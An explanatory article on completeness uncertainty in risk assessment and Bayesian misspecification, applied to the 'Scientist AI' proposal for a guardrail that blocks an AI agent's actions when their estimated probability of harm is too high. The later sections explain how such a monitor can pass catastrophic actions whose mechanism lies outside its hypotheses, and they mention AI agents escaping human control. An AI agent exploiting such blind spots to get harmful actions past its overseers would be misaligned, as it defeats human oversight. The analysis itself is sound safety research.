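# Completeness uncertainty: catastrophic mechanisms missing from a model's hypothesis space

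## What a risk model leaves out, and what a Bayesian model assumes

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about a risk estimate that arises because the estimate may leave out some causes of harm. The term is used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which engineers list the accidents that could happen at a nuclear plant or similar system, estimate how often each would occur and how bad it would be, and add up the results. A cause missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however large its actual risk. Bayesian models have a similar problem. A Bayesian model predicts by weighing a set of rival theories against the data, and it cannot identify the true theory if the set does not include it. Statisticians call such a set misspecified. Both problems have recently arisen in AI safety, where some researchers want a Bayesian system to judge whether an AI agent's next action is too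 dangerous to allow.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo nuclear test is often used as an example of a calculation with something missing. The United States set off the thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for a US defence agency, puts the number of island residents overexposed to radiation at about 665. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives the range the designers had allowed for as 4 to 8 megatons. If that is right, the yield was almost twice the largest they thought possible, so the mistake was in the range itself and not an unlucky draw within it.

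The usual explanation is that the designers missed a reaction. The fusion fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium (a fusion fuel) when a neutron strikes it, but supposedly overlooked what fast neutrons would do to the rest, which was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal fight over the Large Hadron Collider, takes this story from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg as an example of incomplete modelling, then asks whether the theoretical work behind the collider's safety case could be flawed in the same way.

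The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), writing from Los Alamos, call it false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They grant that physicists in 1954 had poor data on the reaction. A paper from the month of the test put the chance of one tritium-producing channel at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction, and Los Alamos raised its own figure more than sixfold by July. But when modern Los Alamos codes recalculated the explosion, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at the Livermore weapons laboratory got similar results with that laboratory's codes. The paper doesn't give the details of these calculations, so outsiders cannot check them, though nobody is better placed to know than the two laboratories. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause involved the equations of state, the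 formulas for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they say the full reason may never be known.

The Bravo prediction failed badly and hurt people, but it is no longer a clear case of an omitted mechanism, meaning a causal route to harm that the analysts left out altogether. If the equations of state were at fault, the designers included the right physics but used bad numbers or formulas for it. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, and seventy years later nobody can say for certain which one this was. Risk analysts have separate terms for them.

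### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the field its working definition of risk in 1981. To state a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One answer to each gives a scenario, its likelihood and its damage, and the risk is the full set of such triplets. (They saw that no list would be finished, and proposed a category for the scenarios nobody had listed.)

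For a nuclear plant, the list contains a great many scenarios, and analysts build it with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, which disturbs the plant, and branches at each point where a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence. A fault tree starts from a failure on one of those branches and works back to the combinations of smaller failures, called basic events, that would produce it.

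Take a plant that loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years on average. (The numbers here are invented.) It has two diesel generators for such occasions, and either one is enough. Each fails to start 2% of the time. The fault tree for "no emergency power" has two routes to the top: both generators fail independently, with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or a single shared cause such as contaminated fuel stops both, with probability 0.001. Together that makes 0.0014. Suppose also that in one case out of ten nobody restores power before the reactor core overheats. The frequency of the whole sequence is then

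$$0.05 \times 0.0014 \times 0.1 = 0.000007 \text{ per year,}$$

or once in about 140,000 years. The analysts do the same for every other sequence that ends in a damaged core, and the sum is the plant's core damage frequency, one of the main figures a regulator looks at. The loss of all power is a realistic choice of example: Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, note that plant models have attributed 70% or more of core damage frequency to it.

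Now suppose that both generators stand in a basement, and that once in 10,000 years a flood fills it and also brings down the grid. If half of such floods end in core damage, that sequence has a frequency of 0.00005 per year, seven times that of the sequence the analysts worked out. If they never drew the flood tree, their arithmetic is still correct and every number in it may be accurate, but the total leaves out its largest term, which has the same effect as setting that term to zero.

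### The kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance, such as whether a particular generator will start tonight. They call it epistemic when it comes from limits in their knowledge, such as whether the generator's true failure rate is 2% or 3%. The PRA model itself represents aleatory uncertainty, since it consists of probabilities of random events. Learning more leaves a PRA as probabilistic as before and only raises confidence in its predictions, as Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988) explain in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

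The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three kinds of epistemic uncertainty in NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (current revision by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in a model whose structure the analysts take as given, such as failure rates, frequencies of initiating events, and chances of human error. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. This is the easiest of the three kinds of uncertainty to handle, because the right data reduce it. Bohn and colleagues show that when a component is tested repeatedly, the confidence limits close in on the observed fraction of failures and become as narrow as desired with enough trials. But ten thousand start tests in a dry basement would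 settle the generators' failure rate there without reducing the analysts' uncertainty about floods.

Model uncertainty arises when some part of the plant can be represented in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. One example in the NRC guidance is how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once they lose cooling. Another is the success criterion for a system, such as whether an emergency requires one working pump or two, which changes the logic of the fault tree. A few large studies, including the NRC's own NUREG-1150, have kept all the alternatives and given each a weight, but analysts usually pick one model and check how much the result changes under another.

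Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that a model leaves out. Drouin and colleagues divide it into the known and the unknown. Some plants have no earthquake study, or do not model accidents during shutdown. Sometimes analysts lack the resources to model a contributor they believe is small, such as fires started by an earthquake. The profession has not agreed on a method for modelling others, such as the ageing of equipment or the way an organisation runs. Bensi and colleagues note that analysts usually study earthquakes, winds and floods separately, and may miss their combined effects.

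The boundary between known and unknown completeness uncertainty is not sharp. Drouin and colleagues introduce their list of examples with a sentence about the known kind, but the list includes mechanisms left out because "their potential existence has not been recognized", which, taken literally, is the unknown kind. This may be loose drafting, but it also reflects a real difficulty, since people can know of a class of causes without knowing its members. An engineer may be sure that old metal develops cracks in ways nobody has described, yet have no idea which pipe will fail first, or how. The boundary with model uncertainty is not sharp either. An early passage of the guidance classes the exclusion of hazards and accident sequences as model uncertainty, but the chapter on types of uncertainty classes missing contributors as completeness uncertainty.

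The distinction between known and unknown omissions is imprecise, but it matters in practice. Analysts can extend the model to include an omission they can name, or calculate an upper bound on what it might add to the risk. They can do neither for a cause that nobody has thought of, so the NRC uses other means, such as safety margins, to address these.

The three-way division goes back to the 1980s. Bensi and colleagues credit it to Vesely and Rasmuson, who wrote of "physical variability" and "knowledge uncertainty" where later authors say aleatory and epistemic. Not everyone at the time used all three kinds. In a 1988 report for the NRC, Bohn and colleagues recognised only two, uncertainty about the values of parameters and about the choice among alternative modelling hypotheses. They were choosing methods for quantifying the uncertainty in a study of the LaSalle nuclear station, and only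 those two kinds can be calculated, which probably explains why they left out the third.

### What a Bayesian model assumes

Suppose an analyst considers only two theories about the same generators: they fail on 1% of starts, or they fail on 3%. In Bayesian terms, these two theories make up the hypothesis space, the set of theories to which the analyst gives any probability at all. Before looking at data, the analyst gives each theory a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior.

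Then come 100 test starts with three failures. Each theory gives this result some probability, which statisticians call its likelihood. For the 1% theory it is about 0.061 and for the 3% theory about 0.227. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is a theory, $D$ is the data, and the sum in the denominator runs over every theory in the space. The resulting posterior probability is 0.21 for the 1% theory and 0.79 for the 3% theory.

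To predict the next start, a Bayesian does not choose the better theory and discard the other. The prediction is an average of what the theories predict, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

$$0.21 \times 0.01 + 0.79 \times 0.03 = 0.0258$$

This is posterior averaging, and risk analysts already do something like it. To find the chance that both generators fail independently on the same night, one could square 0.0258, which gives about 0.00067. Averaging the two theories' answers (0.0001 and 0.0009) by their posterior weights instead gives 0.00073. The second figure is right if both machines share the same unknown failure rate, because whatever makes one worse than expected makes the other worse too. The NRC guidance calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and tells analysts to watch for it wherever the same data feed two or more basic events.

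The denominator of Bayes' rule sums over only the theories in the hypothesis space, so the posterior probabilities always sum to one over that set, however poor the set is. Reading them as the probabilities that each theory is true therefore assumes that the true theory is in the space and has a prior above zero. This condition is called realizability, and a space that fails it is misspecified.

By this strict standard, the example is misspecified if the true rate is 2%. This does little harm and is easy to fix by including every rate from 0 to 100% in the hypothesis space and spreading the prior over them. The data will then concentrate the posterior near the true rate. But the enlarged space still omits the flood, because every hypothesis in it describes two generators that fail independently at some fixed rate, and none describes water stopping both at once. The term "misspecified" therefore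 covers everything from a slightly wrong rate to a missing catastrophe, without distinguishing between them.

### One vocabulary in terms of the other

The three kinds of epistemic uncertainty fit the Bayesian terms fairly well once known and unknown omissions have separate rows.

| Kind of uncertainty | In the generator example | In Bayesian terms |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Does a generator fail on 1% of starts, or 3%? | The posterior spreads over values within one structure |
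| Model | Is one working generator enough, or does the plant need both? | The posterior spreads over rival structures |
| Completeness, known | The analysts know about floods and have made no flood study | A hypothesis that someone could write down and has not |
| Completeness, unknown | It has occurred to nobody that water could reach the basement | Outside every hypothesis |

It helps to keep scenarios and hypotheses apart here, because both get added up. A hypothesis is a claim about how the world works. A scenario is something that could happen in the world as that hypothesis describes it. If the scenarios do not overlap, the full calculation has one sum inside another:

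$$P(\text{harm} \mid D) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid D) \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)$$

The inner sum is the PRA, taken over the harmful scenarios $s$ that hypothesis $h$ contains. The outer sum averages the result over the posterior on hypotheses. Parameter and model uncertainty belong to the outer sum, because a Bayesian can assign probabilities to the alternatives and update them with data. An unrecognised mechanism is missing from the inner sum under every hypothesis, so reweighting the hypotheses cannot add it to the total.

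The mapping describes what a Bayesian could do with the first two kinds of uncertainty, but practice falls well short of it. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that most PRAs do not include weighted alternative models. Where analysts do assign weights, they rely on expert opinion, which Bohn and colleagues thought was the only method available for quantifying uncertainty about modelling hypotheses. A working PRA can therefore be overconfident about alternatives its analysts knew about, even apart from any they missed.

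### The question for a Bayesian guardrail

The Scientist AI proposal brings these two literatures together. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, could escape human control. They propose building a system that only explains and predicts. Its world model would generate theories to account for data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded what people had decided to tolerate. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to improve with computing power, because training aims at a single correct answer and more computation brings the system closer to it.

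That answer is the probability of harm given the theories under consideration. If none of those theories includes the mechanism by which an action would lead to disaster, the action would get a low probability of harm and pass the guardrail, even with an exact posterior and a strict threshold. A world model that writes its own theories may cover a far wider hypothesis space than a list written by a team of engineers, which makes such a gap less likely but doesn't rule it out. How anyone relying on the probability should handle mechanisms that may be missing depends a good deal on how much of the risk in past systems came from causes their analysts had left out, and on whether people or machines can notice such an omission before it does harm.

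## Why averaging over hypotheses cannot supply a missing mechanism

A guardrail of the kind proposed for the Scientist AI needs one number for each action an agent wants to take: the probability that the action causes harm. The obvious way to get it is posterior averaging. In the notation of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the number is

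$$P(H \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H \mid x, \tau)$$

Here $H$ is harm, $x$ is the proposed action and its circumstances, $D$ is again the data, and each $\tau$ is a hypothesis.

### The average stays within the range of the hypotheses

Let $m$ be the lowest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set gives for this action, and $M$ the highest. The weights are never negative and they add up to one, so

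$$m = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, m \;\le\; \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H \mid x, \tau)$$

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, P(H \mid x, \tau) \;\le\; \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, M = M$$

If the risk of an action is at most 1 in 100,000 under every hypothesis, the average risk is too, whatever the prior and however many observations have been made. More computing power doesn't change this, because the bound holds even when averaging over the exact posterior.

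Data also cannot add a hypothesis that the set omits. Omitting a hypothesis has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so the hypothesis stays at zero even if it predicted every observation perfectly. A hypothesis with a tiny prior can still become probable, because repeated updates can multiply a small probability into a large one.

Bengio and colleagues state that they assume realizability. They illustrate their approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging amounts to a vote, and the majority may outvote the member who is right, so Bengio and colleagues prefer to act on the most alarming theory that is still plausible. But both rules consider only the committee's theories, so neither can account for a catastrophic mechanism that all of those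 theories omit.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine repeats the same operation many times. Hypothesis A puts the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000,000 per operation and hypothesis B puts it at 1 in 100,000. The analysts give each a prior of one half, so the average starts at 5.5 in a million. In fact a mechanism that neither hypothesis includes makes the true rate 1 in 1,000. (The numbers are invented.)

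The probability that the first 1,000 operations pass without harm is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. In that case the average falls very slightly, to 5.48 in a million, because a harmless record fits A a little better than B. This moves it further from the true rate.

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 operations causes harm, which is the number to expect at the true rate. B gave this record a probability of about 0.0099 and A gave it about 0.0010. The posterior moves to 0.91 for B and 0.09 for A, and the average becomes

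$$0.092 \times 0.000001 + 0.908 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0000092,$$

or 9.2 in a million. That is still about 100 times too low. Ten harms in 10,000 operations would bring the average to 10 in a million, which is B's rate, and further harms could not raise it past that point.

The record was unlikely under both hypotheses, with a probability of only 1% even under B. The posterior does not show this, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two likelihoods. Analysts who looked at the likelihoods themselves would have reason to suspect that something was missing, but they would be testing the model, which is not part of the averaging.

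If the analysts had instead thought of the mechanism and given it a prior of just 1%, with A and B sharing the rest, its posterior probability after the same single harm would have been about 41%. The average would have been about 4 in 10,000, within a factor of three of the true value. Averaging works quite well for a mechanism that the analysts think unlikely, provided they have listed it.

### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is wrong

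In the example, the posterior moved towards B, the less wrong of the two. Statisticians have theorems about when this happens in general. Some call the situation M-open. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, traces the term to Bernardo and Smith, who used it for Bayesian updating with a model that the analyst knows is misspecified.

The basic argument is short. Each new observation $z$ multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average step is

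$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_{\tau_1}(z)}{P_{\tau_2}(z)}\right] = D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau_2) - D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau_1)$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true distribution and $D(\tau^* \,\|\, \tau)$ is the relative entropy of the hypothesis $\tau$: how much worse it predicts each observation, on average, than the truth would. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If $\tau_1$ has the smaller relative entropy, the logarithm of the odds drifts in its favour at a steady rate, so the odds themselves grow exponentially.

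Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. The set can have more than one member, and Berk gave an example in which the division of posterior probability among the members never settles. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the theorem in the form economists use, in which the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the least relative entropy to the truth.

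Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for hypothesis spaces too rich to describe with a fixed list of parameters, and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. Their main conditions are these:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The best hypothesis in the set has a finite relative entropy to the truth.
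- The prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that best hypothesis.
- The space is not too complex, by a measure that counts how many pieces it takes to cover it.

These conditions can fail in ordinary problems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, ran simple linear regressions in which the model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. The data broke that assumption but contained no outliers. As the sample grew, the posterior concentrated on increasingly poor models with more and more dimensions. A guardrail would have particular trouble with the first condition, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the assumption of independent, identically distributed data unrealistic, and they prove separate results without it.

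However, a hypothesis space can lack the exact truth without doing harm. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) considers a continuous true curve when every hypothesis is a decision tree. No tree matches the curve exactly, but some come arbitrarily close, so the infimum of the relative entropy is zero, and the posterior still concentrates around the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart similarly found that a regression model that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve. A false assumption about one thing may therefore leave the answer about another intact, but it becomes a problem for a guardrail when the false assumption is about the harm itself.

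Kleijn and van der Vaart also point out that hypotheses can agree wherever observations fall and differ elsewhere. Data cannot then distinguish between them. This is usually the case with catastrophes. One hypothesis may imply that a flood would stop both generators, and another that it would stop neither. If no flood has yet reached the basement, both have predicted the records equally well, so their relative odds are still those set by the prior. Even a mechanism that somebody did list may therefore carry only the weight that person happened to give it.

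### Rare harm counts for little in the fit

Least relative entropy is a sensible meaning of "least wrong" for someone who wants good predictions on the whole. It is a poor one for someone who mainly cares about rare disasters. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with true probability $q$ and hypothesised probability $p$, relative entropy has a simple formula, which *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn with misspecified models, uses in its own analysis:

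$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Take hypothesis B from the example, so that $q = 0.001$ and $p = 0.00001$:

$$D = 0.001 \ln 100 + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.99999} \approx 0.0046 - 0.0010 = 0.0036 \text{ nats}$$

B loses 0.0036 nats per operation by understating the rate of harm by a factor of 100. When a hypothesis's rate $p$ is much smaller than the true rate $q$, the loss is close to $q(\ln(q/p) - 1)$. For a given error factor, the loss shrinks in proportion as the harm gets rarer, but it grows only with the logarithm of the error. If the true rate were 1 in a million and a hypothesis put it at 1 in ten billion, the hypothesis would be wrong by a factor of 10,000 but would lose only about 0.000008 nats per operation.

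Ordinary data can easily outweigh losses of this size. Suppose that each operation also produces a routine reading, either above or below its usual level, and that the true chance of a high reading is 50%. Hypothesis B gets this chance exactly right. A third hypothesis, C, has the true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 but puts the chance of a high reading at 55%. If readings and harms are independent, the losses add. C's total loss is 0.0050 nats, all from the reading, and B's is 0.0036 nats, all from the harm, so the data favor B over C.

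The difference is only 0.0014 nats per operation, and chance could hide it for the first few tens of thousands of operations. But over 100,000 operations with the expected number of harms, about a hundred, it adds up to 141 nats, or odds of more than $10^{60}$ to one in favour of B. The posterior is then almost certain of B, even though B predicts only one harm over that many operations.

This result depends on each hypothesis tying a harm rate to a reading. A modeller who gave the harm rate and the reading separate parameters could combine B's reading with C's harm rate and avoid the problem. Engineers often build models this way. It is less clear that anyone could do so for broad theories of how the world works, in which one set of assumptions determines the predictions about both everyday and rare events.

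*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* reviews work by Bissiri and others that treats the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. The solution balances closeness to the prior against closeness to the data, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. On that view, the posterior is still valid under misspecification for anyone who accepts the criterion. But someone relying on a guardrail would probably not accept it, because the logarithmic score ignores how bad an outcome is and penalises a wrongly predicted meter reading as much as a wrongly predicted meltdown of the same probability.

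### Strong confidence among wrong models

In the cases so far, the less wrong hypothesis has ended up with the higher posterior probability, given enough data. With limited data it may not, and the posterior may still be very confident. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem because biologists using Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees kept getting suspiciously high probabilities. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999. Analyses of the same data with different models or choices of species sometimes gave conflicting trees, each with near certainty.

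Their simplest case is a fair coin. The analyst compares two wrong models with equal priors: heads come up 40% of the time, or 60%. Both are equally wrong, and nothing in the data can favour either. One might hope for a posterior near one half. But in 1,000 tosses, 506 heads are enough to give the 60% model a posterior above 99%. Yang and Zhu calculated how often the posterior stays between 1% and 99%:

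| Number of tosses | Chance of a posterior between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

With a million tosses, then, one of the two wrong models almost always gets more than 99% of the probability, and which one depends on chance. Before any tosses, the average of 40% and 60% is 50%, which is correct. Afterwards the average is almost always close to 40% or 60%, so the analyst predicts worse than before seeing the data.

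When one model is slightly less wrong, it eventually gets the higher posterior as data accumulate, but this can take many observations. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a 42% one, which is closer to the truth. At 1,000 tosses, the other model, now the worse of the two, still got a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. This happened in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. The problem requires models that are wrong in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 40% with 42%, which are wrong in the same direction, the better model dominated.

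They then simulated DNA for four species. The true tree had a very short internal branch, so the data contained only a weak signal about which species were most closely related. Different sites in the DNA evolved at different rates, while the model used for the analysis assumed a single rate. All three possible trees were therefore wrong as statistical models, but the true tree was the least wrong. The results below are from 1,000 simulated datasets at each length.

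| Length of DNA (sites) | True tree's posterior below 1% | A wrong tree's posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 made the errors about three or four times as common, and only much more data removed them. The simulation was built to be hard, with a branch so short that the trees nearly tie, so its error rates do not apply to other problems. But in other problems too, a posterior can be sharply concentrated when the data contain almost no information about the question, and a user who sees only the posterior cannot distinguish this from real knowledge.

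Yang and Zhu note a possible defence, that the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. Adding the fair coin to the set would fix the coin example. That is correct, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know what to add. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident? (2024)*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, concludes that there is still no theory covering both continuous parameters and discrete lists of models. Statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian updating for the parameters but wary of it for the lists, although one can embed any such list in a continuous space.

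### Three ways for a mechanism to be absent

None of this means that every omitted mechanism ruins the average. It depends on what probability the harmful outcome gets without it.

**A model can lack the mechanism and still give the harm about the right probability.** Analysts who have never thought of floods might estimate how often plants lose both generators from the records of many plants, some of which flooded. Their estimate would then include the effect of flooding. In the machine example, the analysts could drop A and B and spread their prior evenly over every harm rate from 0 to 100%. The highest rate in the set is now 100%, so the range proof no longer keeps the average low. After one harm in 1,000 operations, the average is 2 in 1,002, or about twice the true rate, although no hypothesis describes the cause.

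Averaging can still give a usable estimate when a mechanism is missing in this way, but only if the record includes the harm or the prior allows for a high rate, and only if the action in question resembles those on record. Suppose the hidden mechanism works only in wet weather, which affects one operation in 100, and then causes harm one time in ten. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. A model that ignores the weather will learn that rate and apply it to every operation, which is correct on average but understates the risk of wet operations by a factor of 100. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 100 will then allow the wet operations, though their risk is ten times the threshold.

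**The outcome is nearly impossible under every hypothesis.** This is the case with A and B. The model has a variable for the harm and gives the guardrail a probability for it, but that probability cannot exceed the highest one assigned by any hypothesis in the set. Averaging cannot correct this, even with an exact posterior and unlimited data. A model that gives the harm a probability of exactly zero is a little safer in one respect, because it fails visibly. If the harm happens, every likelihood is zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. With a probability of 1 in 100,000, the calculation still works and keeps producing reasonable-looking figures.

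The guarantee in the newer work on the Scientist AI does not cover a missing mechanism. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. But they measure safety against the Bayesian posterior rather than the true distribution, and they acknowledge that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". A predictor could meet their standard perfectly and still report 9.2 in a million for the machine.

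**The outcome has no variable.** A nuclear model may track whether the core is damaged but not whether a flood washes stored chemicals into a town's drinking water. The model then gives no probability for that harm, not even a low one, so averaging over hypotheses cannot produce one. A user may add up the harms the model does report and mistake the sum for the total.

A system can be built to make this gap less likely. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe in 2026 uses a vast set of true-or-false variables, each named by a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code, so any harm that someone can state could in principle have a variable. But the guardrail estimates the probability of specific harms, and somebody or something still has to specify them. Even when the polluted water has a variable, its estimated probability depends on the hypotheses. If none of them connects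 the flood to the chemical store, the harm is again nearly impossible under every one.

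## The case for cautious harm bounds over a broad posterior

The researchers who proposed the Scientist AI accept that a Bayesian guardrail can weigh only the theories it contains. They want to make the set of theories broad enough that it very probably includes the true one, and then block any action that is dangerous under some plausible theory in the set. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and their co-authors have proved bounds on the risk of the actions such a guardrail allows. The proofs assume that the true theory is in the set.

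### Why a single model is overconfident

Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting it until it fits the data, but often many different networks would fit equally well. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues observe that standard training objectives do not reward keeping more than one explanation, so training can settle on one arbitrarily. Suppose an action is harmless under one explanation and deadly under another that fits the data equally well. A network that has settled on the first will rate the action as safe with high confidence.

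More data of the same kind may not help. In his 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio points out that several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of observational data. Suppose a warning light always comes on when a pump fails. The failing pump might trigger the light, or a fault in the light's circuit might stop the pump. The records fit both theories, but the theories predict different results if somebody disconnects the light. An agent that acts in the world will often make changes like this, so it needs to know which theory is right.

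A Bayesian predictor keeps both theories and weights them by their posterior probabilities. To make the set of theories broad, Bengio and colleagues put no limit on a theory's length, but they halve its prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. Ten extra bits therefore make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the start. They acknowledge that the choice of language for writing theories matters and that how to choose it is an open question.

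The broadest version of this idea comes from an earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). It considers a set that includes, roughly, every probabilistic theory that a computer program can approximate. Cohen and Hutter think this set is large enough that assuming it contains the truth is "innocuous". If the world follows any computable law, the theory that describes it is in the set.

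### Acting on the most alarming plausible theory

Averaging over a broad posterior can still be unsafe, because the true theory may have little weight. In the committee illustration from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one unknown member has the correct theory. As an invented example, suppose there are ten equally plausible members. Nine put the chance that an action causes harm at 1 in 10,000, and the tenth puts it at 1 in 2. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold allows the action. If the tenth member is right, the guardrail has allowed an action with a 50% chance of causing harm.

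The committee could use its highest estimate instead. That estimate is at least as high as the correct member's, so it is an upper bound on the true risk even if nobody knows which member is correct. In practice, some theories fit the data far better than others, so Bengio and colleagues use posterior probabilities to decide which members' estimates to consider.

This rule also helps when the data cannot distinguish two theories because they differ only about a disaster that has not happened yet. If the theory that predicts the disaster has a prior of 1%, it contributes only 1% of its harm estimate to the average, whereas the cautious rule counts the estimate in full, provided the theory's posterior is above the cutoff. Bengio compares this to the way people hesitate when they think of a plausible worst case. He argues that an action is safe to take if no plausible hypothesis predicts major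 harm.

The Scientist AI papers use different rules for when the guardrail should block the system. The 2025 proposal mostly describes a threshold on the averaged probability of harm, but would also let the guardrail block an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail withholds any output that would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above their level when the system abstains.

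### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues published their theorems in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The first theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the set of theories is countable, that each theory is a different distribution, and that the true theory has a prior probability above zero.

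Each theory $\tau$ has a posterior probability $p_\tau$ and implies a probability of harm $h_\tau$ for the proposed action. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product $p_\tau h_\tau$, which is both plausible and alarming, and uses that theory's $h_\tau$ as its estimate. An invented example with three theories shows how this works.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
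|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The guardrail picks B and estimates the risk at 50%. Averaging would have given 7.2%. The 50% estimate is too high if A is true, which is an error on the safe side, and too low if C is true, because the real risk is then 90%.

Proposition 3.3 rules out the second kind of error once there is enough data. With independent data, the posterior on the true theory $\tau^*$ tends to one, so from some point on the true theory has the highest posterior. Call the theory that the guardrail picks $\tilde\tau$. Then

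$$p_{\tau^*} h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; p_{\tilde\tau} h_{\tilde\tau} \;\ge\; p_{\tau^*} h_{\tau^*}$$

The first inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. The second holds because the guardrail picked the theory with the largest product. Dividing by $p_{\tau^*}$ gives $h_{\tilde\tau} \ge h_{\tau^*}$, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds for every proposed action because the argument assumes nothing about the action.

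Proposition 3.3 does not specify how much data this takes. A user cannot tell whether the theory with the highest posterior is true or is a wrong theory that chance has favoured so far. The theorem therefore describes the guardrail's eventual behaviour, and a user who must decide today cannot be sure of having enough data for it to apply.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws and its posterior on the true theory may never approach one. Bengio and colleagues prove that this posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far, which is a weaker result than convergence to one but more useful in practice.

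The proof follows the odds against the true theory. Each new observation $z$ multiplies the odds of a rival $\tau$ against the truth by $P_\tau(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$, where each probability takes the earlier observations into account. Since the world produces $z$ with probability $P_{\tau^*}(z)$, the average multiplier is

$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{P_\tau(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)} = \sum_z P_\tau(z) \;\le\; 1$$

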